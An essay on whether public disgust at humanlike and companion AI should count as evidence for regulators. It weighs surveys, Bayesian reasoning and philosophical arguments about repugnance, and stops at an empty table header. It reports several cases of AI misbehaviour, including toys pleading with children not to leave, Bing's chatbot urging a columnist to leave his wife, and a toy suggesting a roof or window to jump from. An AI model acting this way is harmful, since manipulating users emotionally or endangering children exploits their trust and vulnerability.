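# Should Public Disgust at Humanlike AI Count as Evidence in Governance?

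## The question and the terms it uses

Humanlike AI, also known as anthropomorphic AI, is artificial intelligence that looks, speaks or behaves as if it were a person. It includes robots with faces, voice assistants that laugh and sigh, and companion chatbots, which people build or use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Many people recoil from such systems, sometimes before they can say why. Legislators have begun to restrict some of them. New York will bar a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18, as Levy reported in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). A separate question is whether the recoil itself should carry weight in such decisions. People may be reacting to real dangers, such as manipulation and misplaced attachment, or only to the newness of the technology.

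In January 2026 Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, brought Miko, a friendly-looking toy robot with a built-in chatbot, into a Senate hearing on children and technology. *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (Klein, 2026) reports that she was disturbed by what it tells children. The toy calls itself their best friend, asks them to bring it along and says "please don't go!" when they leave. Blackburn called this "so damaging." Many parents seem less troubled. In a survey of 1,004 parents of children up to age 8, 49% had bought such a toy or were considering one.

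Blackburn's remark mixes a feeling (she was disturbed) with a claim (the toy damages children). The feeling might be good evidence for the claim, poor evidence, or none. Her reaction also missed a separate problem. When a tester posing as a child asked the Miko 3 model for a good place to jump from, the toy suggested "Your roof or a window" and added a reminder to be safe. That answer is alarming, but a search engine could have given it. Nothing about it is humanlike, so a person who recoils only from machines that act like friends would not notice it.

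Others share the senator's reaction. The AI Security Institute, a UK government body, surveyed about 1,500 British adults in March 2024 and reported the results in *Should AI systems behave like people?* Of the respondents, 61% opposed letting a chatbot express joy or loneliness, and 19% were in favour.

### What counts as humanlike

People readily attribute human qualities to machines. Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 chatbot ELIZA did only rudimentary text processing, yet its users often credited it with motives and understanding, even when they knew its limits. The reference article *AI anthropomorphism* distinguishes this tendency, called anthropomorphism, from anthropomorphic design, the use of appearance, behaviour and language to trigger it. Regulators can set rules for the design but can do little about the tendency itself.

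Researchers sort the designs in different ways. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) tracks 14 behaviours in four groups: claims to be a person, claims to have a body, expressions of internal states, and attempts to build a relationship with the user. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026) lists 17 behaviours in five groups. It defines humanlike behaviour so broadly that it includes replies opening with "As an AI language model, I", which identify the system as a machine. That breadth suits a study of language, but a coarser division into five forms works better for studying what people recoil from.

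Emotional language is the mildest of these forms. A chatbot that is "happy to help" uses a stock phrase, which 52% of the British respondents thought acceptable and 26% saw as a problem. Claimed feelings go further because the system asserts that it has an inner state. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (2025) records one system's output about interaction with people: "Yes, I crave [interaction] very much". The two forms can be worded very similarly, but the British respondents judged them very differently.

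A simulated relationship adds a particular user and a history. The system plays a friend or lover, remembers past conversations, and behaves as though the user's absence mattered to it. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, one user says that when they tell a character they will be away, "it responds as though it is upset and does not want me to go." Some users felt guilty about leaving the chatbot or pursuing relationships offline. The Republic's *Advocacy groups urge parents to avoid AI toys this holiday season* quotes the consumer group U.S. PIRG's finding that some toys also "act dismayed when you say you have to leave." The claimed feeling serves to keep the user in the conversation.

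A voice can suggest emotion even when the words make no claim to it. When OpenAI demonstrated its GPT-4o model in May 2024, the system laughed, paused and teased, and in one demonstration it told a male user in a female voice, "you're making me blush." A body is the most literal form of human likeness. On June 30, 2026, the Chinese company UBTech launched the U1, a line of life-sized robots for companionship and emotional support. The male model is 183 centimetres tall, and the high-end version costs 990,000 yuan, about $137,000, according to Global Times' *Chinese tech firm unveils ‘robot companion’* (2026).

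An AI system can have one of these humanlike forms without the others. For example, a robot with a lifelike face may never claim to feel anything, while a chatbot with no face may declare love in text. Evidence that people recoil from one form is weak evidence about how they react to another, and even weaker evidence about which form does harm.

### Disgust, unease and moral disapproval

Disgust is the emotion of revulsion. It serves mainly to guard against infection and spoiled food, but people also feel it at some conduct that carries no risk of infection. In the bioethics debate, "repugnance" means strong, hard-to-explain revulsion at a practice. A 1997 essay against human cloning by the American bioethicist Leon Kass did much to make the term prominent there.

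Unease is the sense that something is creepy or subtly wrong, and it is closer to fear than to disgust. The best-known case dates from February 2023, when Microsoft's new Bing chatbot told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it was in love with him and urged him to leave his wife. Fortune (2023) reported that the two-hour exchange left Roose "deeply unsettled" and "even frightened," neither of which describes revulsion. Unease is also the usual reaction in the uncanny valley, the proposed dip in liking for figures that are almost human.

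Moral disapproval is the judgement that something is wrong, and a person can hold it calmly. In the autumn of 2025, the startup Friend filled the New York subway with advertisements for a companion pendant that listens to its wearer's conversations. New Yorkers wrote "make a real friend" on the posters, and critics accused the company of profiting from loneliness, according to The Star's *A debate about AI plays out on New York City's subway walls* (2025). Some of the vandals may also have felt sick or spooked, but the accusation about loneliness is a reason that other people can examine and dispute.

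Aversion is a general word for any of these negative gut reactions. Most surveys don't distinguish between them. A respondent who ticks "strongly disagree" beside a statement about AI relationships might be disgusted, frightened or merely unconvinced.

### What a reaction might be evidence of

Public disgust could most obviously be evidence of danger to users, which is what Blackburn had in mind. A central worry is emotional dependence, meaning reliance on an AI system for comfort or company that harms the user or crowds out other people. How useful a reaction is as evidence of danger depends on what causes it. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), one participant objected when a chatbot offered empathy after failing at a task: "I felt they tried to manipulate me a little." An investigator could follow up this suspicion because it concerns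 a specific behaviour. A participant in *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress* (2026) was instead uncomfortable with "the fact that it was not a real person." This discomfort would presumably be the same with a perfectly safe chatbot, so it cannot help distinguish safe chatbots from unsafe ones.

The privacy study also suggests that a lack of disgust may not be evidence of safety. Only a few participants found the empathy manipulative. Almost all reported sharing more when a chatbot seemed empathic, some of them about grief and trauma, and most took no steps to protect their privacy. If those conversations were dangerous, most participants felt drawn in despite the danger.

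A reaction might instead be evidence of moral wrongness, meaning that a practice is wrong even if it injures nobody. In the British survey, people opposed relationships with AI by 65% to 17% even where these might have some therapeutic benefit, such as easing loneliness. Some may have expected other harms to outweigh the benefit. Others probably meant that such a relationship is wrong or degrading in itself, an objection that studies of users' health could not answer.

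What the public values is easier to establish, because the public's reaction is nearly the same thing as what it values. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), from an American nonprofit that studies children and technology, cites a poll in which 22% of parents wanted AI toys to serve as companions and 56% explicitly did not. Those figures are good evidence of what parents want for their children, but very little evidence of whether the toys harm them. The AI Security Institute gave a similar reason for its own survey, saying it wanted to help ensure that researchers and policymakers would not be the only ones deciding what counts as "safe" behaviour in an AI system.

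Finally, aversion might predict resistance to a product. Friend spent about $1 million on 11,000 subway advertisements, as Fortune (2025) reported, and had sold around 3,100 pendants by early October 2025. The graffiti is weak evidence that aversion held down those sales, because a $129 gadget from an unknown company can fail for many reasons. The AI toys also found buyers even though most parents polled did not want a companion for their child. Predicting resistance matters to a government mainly when it plans to deploy humanlike AI itself, in schools or care homes, where people who strongly dislike the technology may refuse to use it.

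Aversion can also be a harm in itself, whatever else it indicates. Roose had trouble sleeping after his conversation with Bing. A commuter who shudders at a carriage full of Friend posters has a worse ride, even if the pendant is harmless. A regulator can weigh that discomfort against the pleasure or comfort that users get from the product without deciding whether the discomfort is justified. It will usually count for little, and for less if people get used to the product or can easily avoid it.

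### When a reaction is evidence at all

A reaction is evidence of a danger only if it occurs more often when the danger is real than when it is not. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new information, makes this exact:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. The prior odds are the regulator's odds that the danger is real before the regulator learns of the reaction, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how often the reaction occurs when the danger is real divided by how often it occurs when the danger is absent.

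Suppose a regulator puts the chance that a new companion product is harmful at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and then learns that people recoil from it. If people recoil from 80% of harmful products and 60% of harmless ones, the likelihood ratio is 80/60, or about 1.33. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 1 to 3, a 25% chance of harm. If people recoil from 80% of harmful products but only 20% of harmless ones, the ratio is 4, the odds become even, and the chance of harm rises to 50%.

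Counting products gives the same answer. Of 100 products, 20 are harmful and 80 are harmless. In the first scenario, people recoil from 16 of the harmful products and 48 of the harmless ones, so a quarter of the 64 that repel them are harmful. In the second, they recoil from 16 of each, so half of the products that repel them are harmful.

The table adds two cases and the chance of harm when people do not recoil. All the figures are invented, and every case starts with a 20% chance of harm.

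| Harmful products that repel people | Harmless products that repel people | Likelihood ratio | Chance of harm if people recoil | Chance of harm if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 80% | 60% | 1.33 | 25% | 11% |
| 80% | 20% | 4 | 50% | 6% |
| 40% | 60% | 0.67 | 14% | 27% |

In the top three rows, people recoil from the same large share of harmful products, but the reaction ranges from worthless to quite informative because they recoil from harmless products at different rates. The complaint that people merely dislike what is new amounts to saying that new products repel them at the same rate whether harmful or not, which makes the ratio 1. The bottom row covers the case where the harmful products are mostly the charming ones. Recoil is then a mild reason for reassurance, and its absence is a reason to worry.

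The strength of the feeling does not enter the formula, except insofar as stronger feelings discriminate better. If a thousand people shudder at the same phrase for the same reason, their reactions are closer to one piece of evidence than to a thousand. A reaction also adds less when it overlaps with other evidence. Once testers have documented that a toy begs children to stay, a senator's discomfort with the begging adds little about the toy, because she is reacting to the same words.

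The ratio also depends on the hypothesis. The same aversion may be strong evidence that the public dislikes a product but weak evidence that the product harms anyone. The ratio is harder to estimate for moral wrongness, because that would require lists of wrong and acceptable practices compiled without relying on anyone's disgust, and the two sides of the argument would not agree on the lists.

### Four positions

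There are four positions on how regulators should treat public disgust at humanlike AI, and three of them come largely from the bioethics debate. Defenders of repugnance hold that people can sense a wrong or a danger through deep revulsion before anyone can explain it, so lawmakers should heed it as a warning. Their opponents hold that disgust should carry no weight in law, because people have felt it just as strongly towards harmless people and practices. A middle position allows disgust to start an inquiry but requires other evidence to settle it. The democratic position gives public aversion some weight because citizens are entitled to a say in the kind of society they live in, whether or not what they object to is dangerous.

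## The case that repugnance is a warning to heed

### Kass's argument against human cloning

Early in 1997, British scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from the cell of an adult animal. President Clinton banned federal funding for research on cloning humans and gave a national bioethics commission ninety days to report. Leon Kass, a University of Chicago professor trained as a physician and biochemist, testified before the commission in March. He published his argument in The New Republic in June as *The Wisdom of Repugnance* and expanded it for a law review under the same title (Kass, 1998).

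Kass begins with the words people were using about human cloning, such as "grotesque," "revolting" and "repulsive." They recoiled, he writes, from the idea of a woman giving birth to a copy of herself or of her dead father, and from the idea of a child made as an exact replacement for one who had died. Most of them could not say why. Kass thinks this does not count against them, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

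1. In some crucial cases, repugnance expresses a wisdom that reason cannot fully put into words.
2. Incest between father and daughter is such a case, even with consent, and so are cannibalism, sex with animals and the mutilation of corpses. Nobody can give an argument fully adequate to the horror, and that failure does not make the horror suspect.
3. Repugnance at human cloning belongs with these cases. People feel it because they sense a violation of things they rightly hold dear, and not because cloning is strange or new.
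4. Widespread repugnance at cloning is therefore prima facie evidence of a violation, meaning evidence that stands until someone rebuts it.
5. So the burden of proof falls entirely on those who would dismiss the repugnance as timidity or superstition.

Kass's argument is more limited than his title suggests. "Revulsion is not an argument," he writes, and he grants that people now calmly accept some practices that once repelled them, though he adds that this is not always an improvement. He then spends several pages on objections that a reader who feels no repugnance can still weigh. He argues that cloning was dangerous. The scientists who made Dolly transferred 277 nuclei, implanted 29 embryos and got one live lamb, and nobody could obtain a future child's consent to such odds. A cloned child would also carry a genotype that had already lived and would be the twin of its own "parent." Finally,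 selecting a child's whole genetic blueprint would turn procreation into manufacture and give parents despotic control over who the child was to be.

Step 3 matters most, and Kass asserts it with little support. People who recoil from cloning can't tell by introspection whether they have sensed a violation or just encountered something strange. His later reasons help, since anyone who finds them convincing has grounds to think the recoil is warranted. But those grounds would justify opposing cloning even if nobody had recoiled.

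Step 5 also requires a stronger claim than step 4 establishes. Repugnance can be evidence of a violation even though the violation remains unlikely, if the likelihood ratio is low. Kass offers no reason to think the ratio is high.

He could reach his conclusion another way, because he thinks the stakes of cloning are enormous. If wrongly allowing a practice does more than three times as much damage as wrongly forbidding it, a 25% chance that the practice is harmful is enough to justify forbidding it. The conclusion would then depend on the size of the stakes, which a regulator would have to establish by other means. The stakes are also easier to limit for most humanlike AI. Cloning a child is permanent, whereas a company can change what a chatbot says overnight, although users who have grown attached to it may suffer.

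### What the model cases show

There are good reasons to condemn every one of Kass's model cases. A father's power over his daughter makes her consent doubtful, and an animal cannot consent to anything. Mutilating a corpse wrongs the mourners and overrides the dead person's wishes. Kass also lists rape and murder, where the reasons are obvious. He even gives a reason for the incest taboo himself, eight pages after suggesting that no argument could be fully adequate to the horror. He says such taboos keep clear who is related to whom and stop people from confusing the roles of parent and lover. He makes this point to use it against cloning, which would also confuse kinship.

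So the cases do not show that a feeling is enough when reasons are missing. Kass's defence would rest on the words "fully adequate." He distrusts anyone who explains the enormity of incest only by the genetic risks of inbreeding, and he is right that this explanation is inadequate, since incest between infertile adults would horrify people too. But that doesn't show that the other reasons are inadequate. Some horror may remain after all the reasons have been given. It might be wisdom, or it might just be what strong emotion is like, and we can't tell which from cases where feeling and reason agree. Kass would need an example of a practice that nearly everyone judges wrong on reflection but that nobody can find a good reason against, and he doesn't give one.

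A defender could instead treat the model cases as a track record. In each case, people feel horror and good reasons turn out to support it, so horror may be a fair guide to new practices whose reasons nobody has worked out yet. This argument is better than the original, but Kass picked the cases from practices that everyone already condemns. They can't show how often people feel horror at practices that turn out to be acceptable, and the likelihood ratio depends on that rate too. Opponents of repugnance can cite many examples of such practices.

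The model cases are also older than cloning and AI. Societies have lived with incest and its consequences for as long as there have been families. Nobody in 1997 had met a cloned person, and companion chatbots that can sustain a convincing romance are only a few years old. Experience may have shaped people's horror at the older practices, but they have not yet had that kind of experience with cloning or AI.

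### Midgley and the "yuk factor"

The British moral philosopher Mary Midgley defended repugnance in a way that avoids much of this difficulty. Her paper *Biotechnology and Monstrosity* (2000) discussed the "yuk factor," a label commentators used, often dismissively, for gut objections to genetic engineering. She argued that such feelings sometimes stem from legitimate objections, which people can in time spell out, weigh, and endorse or dismiss.

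Midgley's chapter *Biotechnology and the Yuk Factor*, in her book *The Myths We Live By*, explains why. She rejects the idea that debates like this one set reason against emotion. Feelings always contain thoughts, often half-formed ones, and people look for reasons in response to feelings they already have. Someone who took only a theoretical interest in slavery or torture, without disgust or outrage, would have "missed the point of morality altogether." But she accepts that disgust can be mistaken, since it can come from a chance association, unfamiliarity or mere physical revulsion, such as a horror of cats. People therefore have to work out what their disgust is about. When somebody calls contraception or farming unnatural, she notes, others can understand the objection, state it more clearly and argue about how much it matters.

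Midgley and Kass disagree about repugnance that nobody can put into words. Kass holds that part of its wisdom may never be expressed and still bind us. Midgley thinks a feeling loses most of its claim on us if honest effort yields no intelligible objection. Her position is easier to defend because it does not depend on the model cases, and it is close to the view that disgust should prompt an inquiry. Later writers on farm animal breeding, including Eckl, follow her in treating rationality as something that well-ordered emotion can itself achieve, though this leaves open which emotions are well ordered.

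Midgley also thinks that objections to an act's consequences and objections to the act itself, which ethicists tend to separate, often belong together. Habitual lying naturally destroys trust, because a liar already treats trust as expendable. People who institute slavery invite resentment in the same way. She calls this getting what one asked for. By this reasoning, a company that sells professions of affection with no affection behind them should not be surprised if its customers come to doubt such professions in general, including those from each other.

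She also observed that objectors to biotechnology seldom worried about the details of a particular proposal. They were troubled by the hype, the money, and the sweeping change of attitude the industry demanded. The same may be true of many people who recoil from humanlike AI. If so, their feeling could be entirely reasonable as a judgement on the whole enterprise and still be useless to an official deciding whether one toy may say "I'm your best friend."

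### The counterfeit-signal argument

An analogy with incest does little to support repugnance at a chatbot. A more promising argument begins with how people read each other. Someone who weeps, laughs or begs a friend to stay is usually in a state of mind that explains the behaviour. The argument goes that humans evolved to respond to such signals at once, because ancestors who stopped to reason about a crying child or an angry neighbour fared worse. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's consumer AI division, describes the resulting habit in *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming* (2025), writing that people attribute consciousness to one another without effort and are naturally inclined to believe that anything that remembers, talks and acts must also feel.

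For most of history, people could fairly safely assume that tender words came from someone with tender feelings, since only another person could keep up such a conversation. Now a chatbot can do it, and on the usual view it has no feelings behind the words. A person who shudders when a toy says "please don't go!" may have registered this mismatch before being able to describe it, much as a customer grows wary of a salesman's warmth before catching him in a lie. The shudder would then be a response to imitated attachment. It would matter because people respond to genuine signs of attachment with trust, care and a sense of obligation, and a convincing imitation can produce the same response with no attachment behind it.

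This account improves on Kass's in one respect. It identifies what people are reacting to, and so predicts mild recoil at stock courtesies and strong recoil at claimed feelings. The British survey fits that prediction, since far more respondents objected to expressions of joy or loneliness than to "happy to help," though they may have disapproved without feeling disgust.

False signals do not always repel people. Audiences weep with actors and enjoy puppets, and nobody proposes to restrict either. The argument must therefore be limited to false signals that are directed at a particular person and invite a real response, without a clear point at which the performance ends.

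A harder problem is that disgust may be an unreliable warning whatever triggers it. People may be reacting to flaws in the imitation, such as a misplaced pause or sympathy that comes too quickly. If so, their disgust will weaken as imitations improve, and the most persuasive systems will provoke it least. Or they may be reacting to the knowledge that a machine is speaking. That reaction would persist even if the imitation were perfect, but safe and unsafe systems would both provoke it, so people who relied on it would reject many harmless systems.

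The argument also assumes that the signal is false. Suleyman says there is "zero evidence" of consciousness in today's AI, but he admits that nobody has direct access to another's consciousness and that one survey lists 22 theories of it. If some future system did feel lonely, people who recoiled when it said so would have mistaken a true signal for a false one.

### Reasons the feeling might express

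Following Midgley, a defender of repugnance should now say what is wrong with a counterfeit. The obvious answer is that it deceives. The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence, holds that nobody should misrepresent AI as a person. It calls doing so for fraud a grave ethical violation, and it also condemns using AI to deceive people in education, relationships and sexual matters. The objection is plainly right when a user believes that a human is typing.

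Deception is less clear when the user knows the truth, as people who sign up for a companion chatbot generally do. Leo XIV (2026), in *Preserving Human Voices and Faces*, a message for the Catholic Church's World Day of Social Communications, suggests how the chatbot might still deceive them. He writes that a chatbot that imitates feelings simulates a relationship, which may be entertaining but deceives people, above all the most vulnerable. A label corrects a user's belief about what the system is, but it may do much less to change the effortless response that Suleyman describes, just as knowing how an optical illusion works doesn't make it vanish.

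Even a user who has no false beliefs about a chatbot can form a one-sided attachment to it. According to *Antiqua et nova*, no AI application can genuinely experience empathy, because an emotion is a way in which a whole person, including the body, relates to the world, and generating a phrase in response to a prompt is not. If this is correct, a user who stays up late to spare a chatbot's feelings is protecting feelings that do not exist. A one-sided attachment is not harmful in itself, since people remain devoted to the dead and to characters in novels. But unlike them, a chatbot can make new requests, and the company that runs it can adjust what it asks for. Leo XIV raises this concern when he warns that chatbots, always available and excessively "affectionate," can become "hidden architects of our emotional states."

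Both Vatican texts also object that such systems displace human ties. *Antiqua et nova* warns that children who grow up with humanlike AI will treat other people as they treat a chatbot, and will see a teacher as a dispenser of information. Leo XIV argues that other people are always different from ourselves, and that we learn to relate by meeting that difference. Someone who turns to AI instead, he says, ends up in "a world of mirrors" where everything is made "in our image and likeness." Kass made a very similar objection to cloning, which he said would let parents make children in an image of their own choosing. The victim in Kass's case, the cloned child, never chose the arrangement. An adult with a companion chatbot did, so respect for that choice counts for more here than it did with cloning, though a child with a talking toy is closer to Kass's case.

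Displacement is the easiest of these objections to test, because researchers can follow users over time and count the hours they spend with friends. It also applies to a different set of systems than revulsion does. *Antiqua et nova* says that AI which helps people form genuine connections with each other can do good, and some of that AI might look or sound quite human. A pleasant AI companion that took up all of its user's evenings would fail the test without disgusting anyone.

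Once the reasons for repugnance are stated, a regulator can check products against them directly by asking whether a chatbot claims to be human, whether it pleads when the user tries to leave, and whether its users see less of their families. Public revulsion is more useful for designs so new that nobody yet knows what to check for, provided that people actually recoil from the dangerous ones.

### Revulsion and reasons in writing about AI

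The psychologist Geoffrey Miller appeals openly to disgust in *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with limited resources. He predicts that moral outrage will delay artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, by driving away researchers, investors and suppliers. He expects humanlike AI to provoke some of that outrage, including "sexual disgust" at erotic chatbots with the voices and mannerisms of a user's neighbours or former lovers, and at sex robots, whose makers the public may come to see as slave traders.

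Miller treats disgust as a force and does not claim that it reveals a danger. In the essay, he takes no position on whether a backlash would be good, but in a reply to a reader below it, he wrote of needing "just the right amount" of stigma, enough to pause AI for a few decades without anyone getting hurt. A campaigner with that aim needs the public to be disgusted, whether or not companion chatbots are what makes AGI risky.

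Miller's account of how the backlash would grow gives further reasons not to treat it as evidence. Generations of films, from *2001* to *The Terminator*, have primed the public, so a trigger only has to connect existing fears to a current product. Journalists will write about sexual AI to provoke as much outrage as possible, because outrage sells. Moral disgust also spreads by contagion, so the stigma reaches even the caterers and cleaners who work for an AI company. If Miller is right, people will recoil from many things that harm nobody. The chatbot modelled on a neighbour is different, because the neighbour has an obvious complaint that doesn't depend on anyone's disgust.

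The Vatican's texts on AI do not follow Kass in appealing to repugnance, although a comment in *Likelihood of an anti-AI backlash*, another post on the Forum, guessed that religious conservatives might oppose AI out of "moral disgust at simulated souls." *Antiqua et nova* comes closest when it warns against trading real relationships for "a lifeless image" and cites two biblical passages on idolatry, but the phrase concludes an argument about empathy and human growth. Leo XIV calls faces and voices sacred, which is a claim about value, and he never says that the reader's discomfort proves it. He has since devoted an encyclical, one of the weightiest forms of papal teaching, to protecting the human person in the age of AI. The Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) notes that he signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's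 letter on the condition of workers.

Suleyman argues from consequences throughout. He fears that people will believe in conscious AI so firmly that they campaign for its rights, that some will lose touch with reality or become dependent, and that societies will split over the question. His remedy is to design AI that does not claim to have feelings or "trigger human empathy circuits." He would also build in moments that break the illusion, and perhaps require them by law. He has a commercial interest in which designs are ruled out, since he also says he is "fixated" on building the most supportive AI companion imaginable.

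Suleyman's essay and Leo XIV's message both assume that humanlike systems will attract people, which is awkward for anyone who wants to apply Kass to AI. Leo XIV wants schools to teach the public to resist this attraction, and Suleyman wants engineers to remove the cues that cause it. Neither measure would be necessary if people could rely on being repelled.

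## The case that disgust should carry no weight

Other writers think people should not rely on disgust even when they feel it. Some point to how the emotion evolved, and others to how little it contributes to moral judgement, the harmless practices that once revolted people, or the harm people have used it to justify. These arguments are independent, and some apply to humanlike AI much more than others.

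### Poison, parasites and social norms

The philosopher Daniel Kelly argues in *Selective Debunking Arguments, Folk Psychology, and Empirical Moral Psychology* that disgust combines two mechanisms, one that evolved to protect the gut from poisonous food and another that evolved to protect the whole body from parasites and infection. Both err on the side of caution, because eating tainted meat could kill our ancestors, while refusing good meat only meant missing a meal. People also learn many of their triggers from those around them, which is why a delicacy in one country can be revolting in another.

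Kelly's second claim is that evolution put this flexibility to new uses. Disgust became attached to social norms and to the boundaries between groups, which have nothing to do with poison or parasites, and it kept its old properties. Some of these now do harm. A sense of contamination helps people avoid contagious disease, but when they apply it to conduct it produces irrational worries about moral taint. Kelly concludes that disgust cannot justify any moral judgement and that people should try to remove its influence from their institutions. His argument runs:

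1. If a psychological mechanism is problematic in a relevant way, and we can identify the judgements it influences, we should discount the intuitions it produces and be suspicious of those judgements.
2. Disgust is problematic in a relevant way, and we can identify the judgements it influences.
3. So we should discount intuitions that come from disgust and be suspicious of the judgements they influence.

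Kelly admits he cannot define "problematic" and expects no general recipe for it. He also accepts that most of our moral psychology has an evolutionary history, and that this history does not by itself discredit a judgement. The argument therefore depends on what is wrong with disgust in particular.

### What a debunking argument has to show

A debunking argument attacks a belief by explaining where it came from. The general form puts a definite condition in place of "problematic":

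1. People hold a belief because a certain process produced it.
2. That process would have produced the belief whether or not it was true.
3. So the belief gains no support from the process.

A successful debunking argument shows that people would be equally likely to hold a belief whether or not it was true (a likelihood ratio of 1). The belief may still be true, but holding it is no evidence for it, just as a thermometer stuck at 39°C is no evidence that a child has a fever. The psychologist Paul Bloom takes this view of moral disgust. According to *The role of disgust in norms* (Clark and Fessler, 2014), he thinks it contributes no more than a "coin toss."

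A tendency to false alarms is not enough to bring the ratio down to 1. Suppose, with invented figures, that disgust makes people refuse 95% of tainted food and 40% of sound food. The ratio is still about 2.4. If the chance that a dish is tainted starts at 20%, it rises to 37% when people are disgusted and falls to 2% when they aren't, so even oversensitive disgust can be informative, and its absence can be especially so.

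Kelly says that disgust is not "even a vaguely reliable indicator of moral wrongness." His argument depends on his claim about social norms, that people learn to be disgusted by whatever their group condemns. If so, a group with bad norms will feel as much disgust as a group with good ones. When only one side of a dispute feels disgust, Kelly regards the difference as an interesting psychological fact with no bearing on who is right.

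To use this argument against aversion to humanlike AI, a sceptic would first have to show that the aversion comes from disgust. Bing's chatbot frightened Kevin Roose, for instance, and an account of disgust as a defence against poison and parasites does not obviously explain fear. The sceptic would also have to identify what triggers the aversion. People who recoil from a robot because its skin looks diseased are reacting to a feature that a harmless robot could also have, but people who recoil from a chatbot because it begs them not to log off may be reacting to behaviour that is itself dangerous.

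Researchers could test this by building two companion chatbots with the same face, voice and manner, only one of which manipulates its users. If people recoiled equally from both, their recoil would not be evidence of manipulation. If they recoiled more from the manipulative one, then no matter how ancient the emotion's origins are, the debunking argument would fail.

Defenders of disgust can reply that a faculty's origin does not show that it is unreliable in a new domain. Vision evolved long before writing, for example, yet people read accurately. But people learn to read with constant correction, whereas someone who recoils from a chatbot seldom finds out whether it was harmful. The reply therefore weakens one objection to relying on disgust but provides no evidence that disgust at AI is reliable.

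Kelly also argues that disgust would not justify moral judgements even if it were reliable. He imagines a person who feels disgust at everything that is really wrong and at nothing else. Her judgements, he argues, would be justified by the standard we use to call her disgust accurate, not by the disgust itself. This seems right about justification, but a regulator needs only evidence, and it should consult such a person because her disgust would reliably indicate what is wrong.

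### Things that are hard to classify

The Finnish scholar Jussi Niemelä's account of disgust fits AI better than Kelly's. He argues that the yuck factor arises partly from violations of "folk biology," the untaught assumptions people use to make sense of living things. In *Yelping at the yuck factor*, Cook summarizes Niemelä's *Bioethics* paper as saying that cloning strikes people as strange because its mechanical, asexual process contradicts those assumptions. People then rationalize the strangeness as a moral objection. But being hard to classify doesn't make something bad or dangerous.

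A chatbot that professes love contradicts a similar assumption, that only beings with minds hold conversations. If that contradiction causes the recoil, a well-behaved companion chatbot should repel people as much as a predatory one. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because people have long enjoyed fables about talking animals. Niemelä's account counts against the counterfeit-signal argument, which starts from a similar mismatch, only if the systems that most violate people's expectations are no more harmful than the rest.

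### Disgust as a performance error

Joshua May's more basic objection, in *Repugnance as Performance Error* (2016), is that people may first condemn a practice, out of fear or concern about harm, and feel disgusted as a result. Appeals to repugnance assume that revulsion leads to the condemnation. If the condemnation comes first, the disgust shows only that people already hold the belief, and offering it as further evidence counts that belief twice.

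May also argues that when disgust does influence a judgement, it acts much as tiredness does. He borrows a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what a speaker understands, and performance, which is how the speaker uses that understanding. A tired speaker who says "You did good" may know that the standard form is "You did well." This is a performance error, so we can't judge the speaker's grasp of English from it. May thinks disgust interferes with moral judgement in the same way, because in experiments it makes people's condemnation slightly harsher but doesn't turn approval into condemnation. If so, disgust cannot be the "wisdom" that Kass describes.

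Unlike tiredness, disgust can be a response to the act someone is judging, such as a chatbot's pleading, and this weakens the comparison between them. Many of those experiments provoke disgust with something unrelated to the question, such as a foul smell. Unsurprisingly, a smell changes few minds about cloning, and we can learn little from that result about disgust at cloning itself.

May's point about double counting is harder to answer. He allows that some people, perhaps including Kass, condemn things because those things disgust them. But Kass appealed to the "widespread repugnances of humankind," so his argument works only if this is true of far more people than himself.

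### Practices that once revolted people

The best-known argument against repugnance is a list of things that people used to find revolting and now accept. The economist Bryan Caplan drew one up on Econlib in 2009, after reading Kass for the first time. It includes vaccination, dissection, religious toleration, Caesarean sections and interracial marriage. Caplan rejects Kass's view even though he is an ethical intuitionist, someone who thinks people can know some moral truths without deriving them from a theory. He separates intuition from strong emotion, and argues that people should calm down before they consult their intuitions because repugnance is "habitually unreliable."

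Caplan would discount repugnance when its object is unfamiliar, when the object involves bodily fluids or the body's inner workings, when other people encourage the repugnance, and when people easily get used to the object. He thinks human cloning meets all four conditions. Humanlike AI is unfamiliar, and journalists and campaigners encourage people to find it repugnant. It hardly involves bodily fluids, except perhaps in the case of sex robots. It is still uncertain whether people will easily get used to it, and people can also get used to things they should have resisted.

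Caplan's distinction between intuition and emotion may matter more here than his conditions do. A calm person can still judge that a company should not build a chatbot to make lonely people feel guilty for leaving, and Caplan's argument does not discredit that judgement.

Interracial marriage and homosexuality are the most damaging cases for defenders of repugnance. Revulsion at both was widespread and intense, and many people believed they were perceiving a moral truth, but the revulsion had not identified any real wrong. Clark and Fessler note that Americans once defended laws against interracial marriage in the language of purity. Today the vast majority of American conservatives approve of such marriages.

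### In vitro fertilization

In vitro fertilization (IVF) is closer to AI because it was a new technology. Doctors fertilize an egg outside the body and place the embryo in the uterus. Louise Brown, the first baby conceived this way, was born in England on July 25, 1978. Reason's *From Yuck to Yippee* presents IVF as a typical case of public horror turning into warm acceptance, and predicts the same for cloned children.

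The polls support part of that story. Weber's *Pandora's Baby*, a review of Robin Marantz Henig's history of IVF, gives the result of a 1969 poll. The Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979) reprints two surveys taken within two weeks of Brown's birth. The Conversation's *Scared of CRISPR* and Gallup's *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos* give later American figures, and *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* gives Australian ones.

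| Date and respondents | Result | Source |
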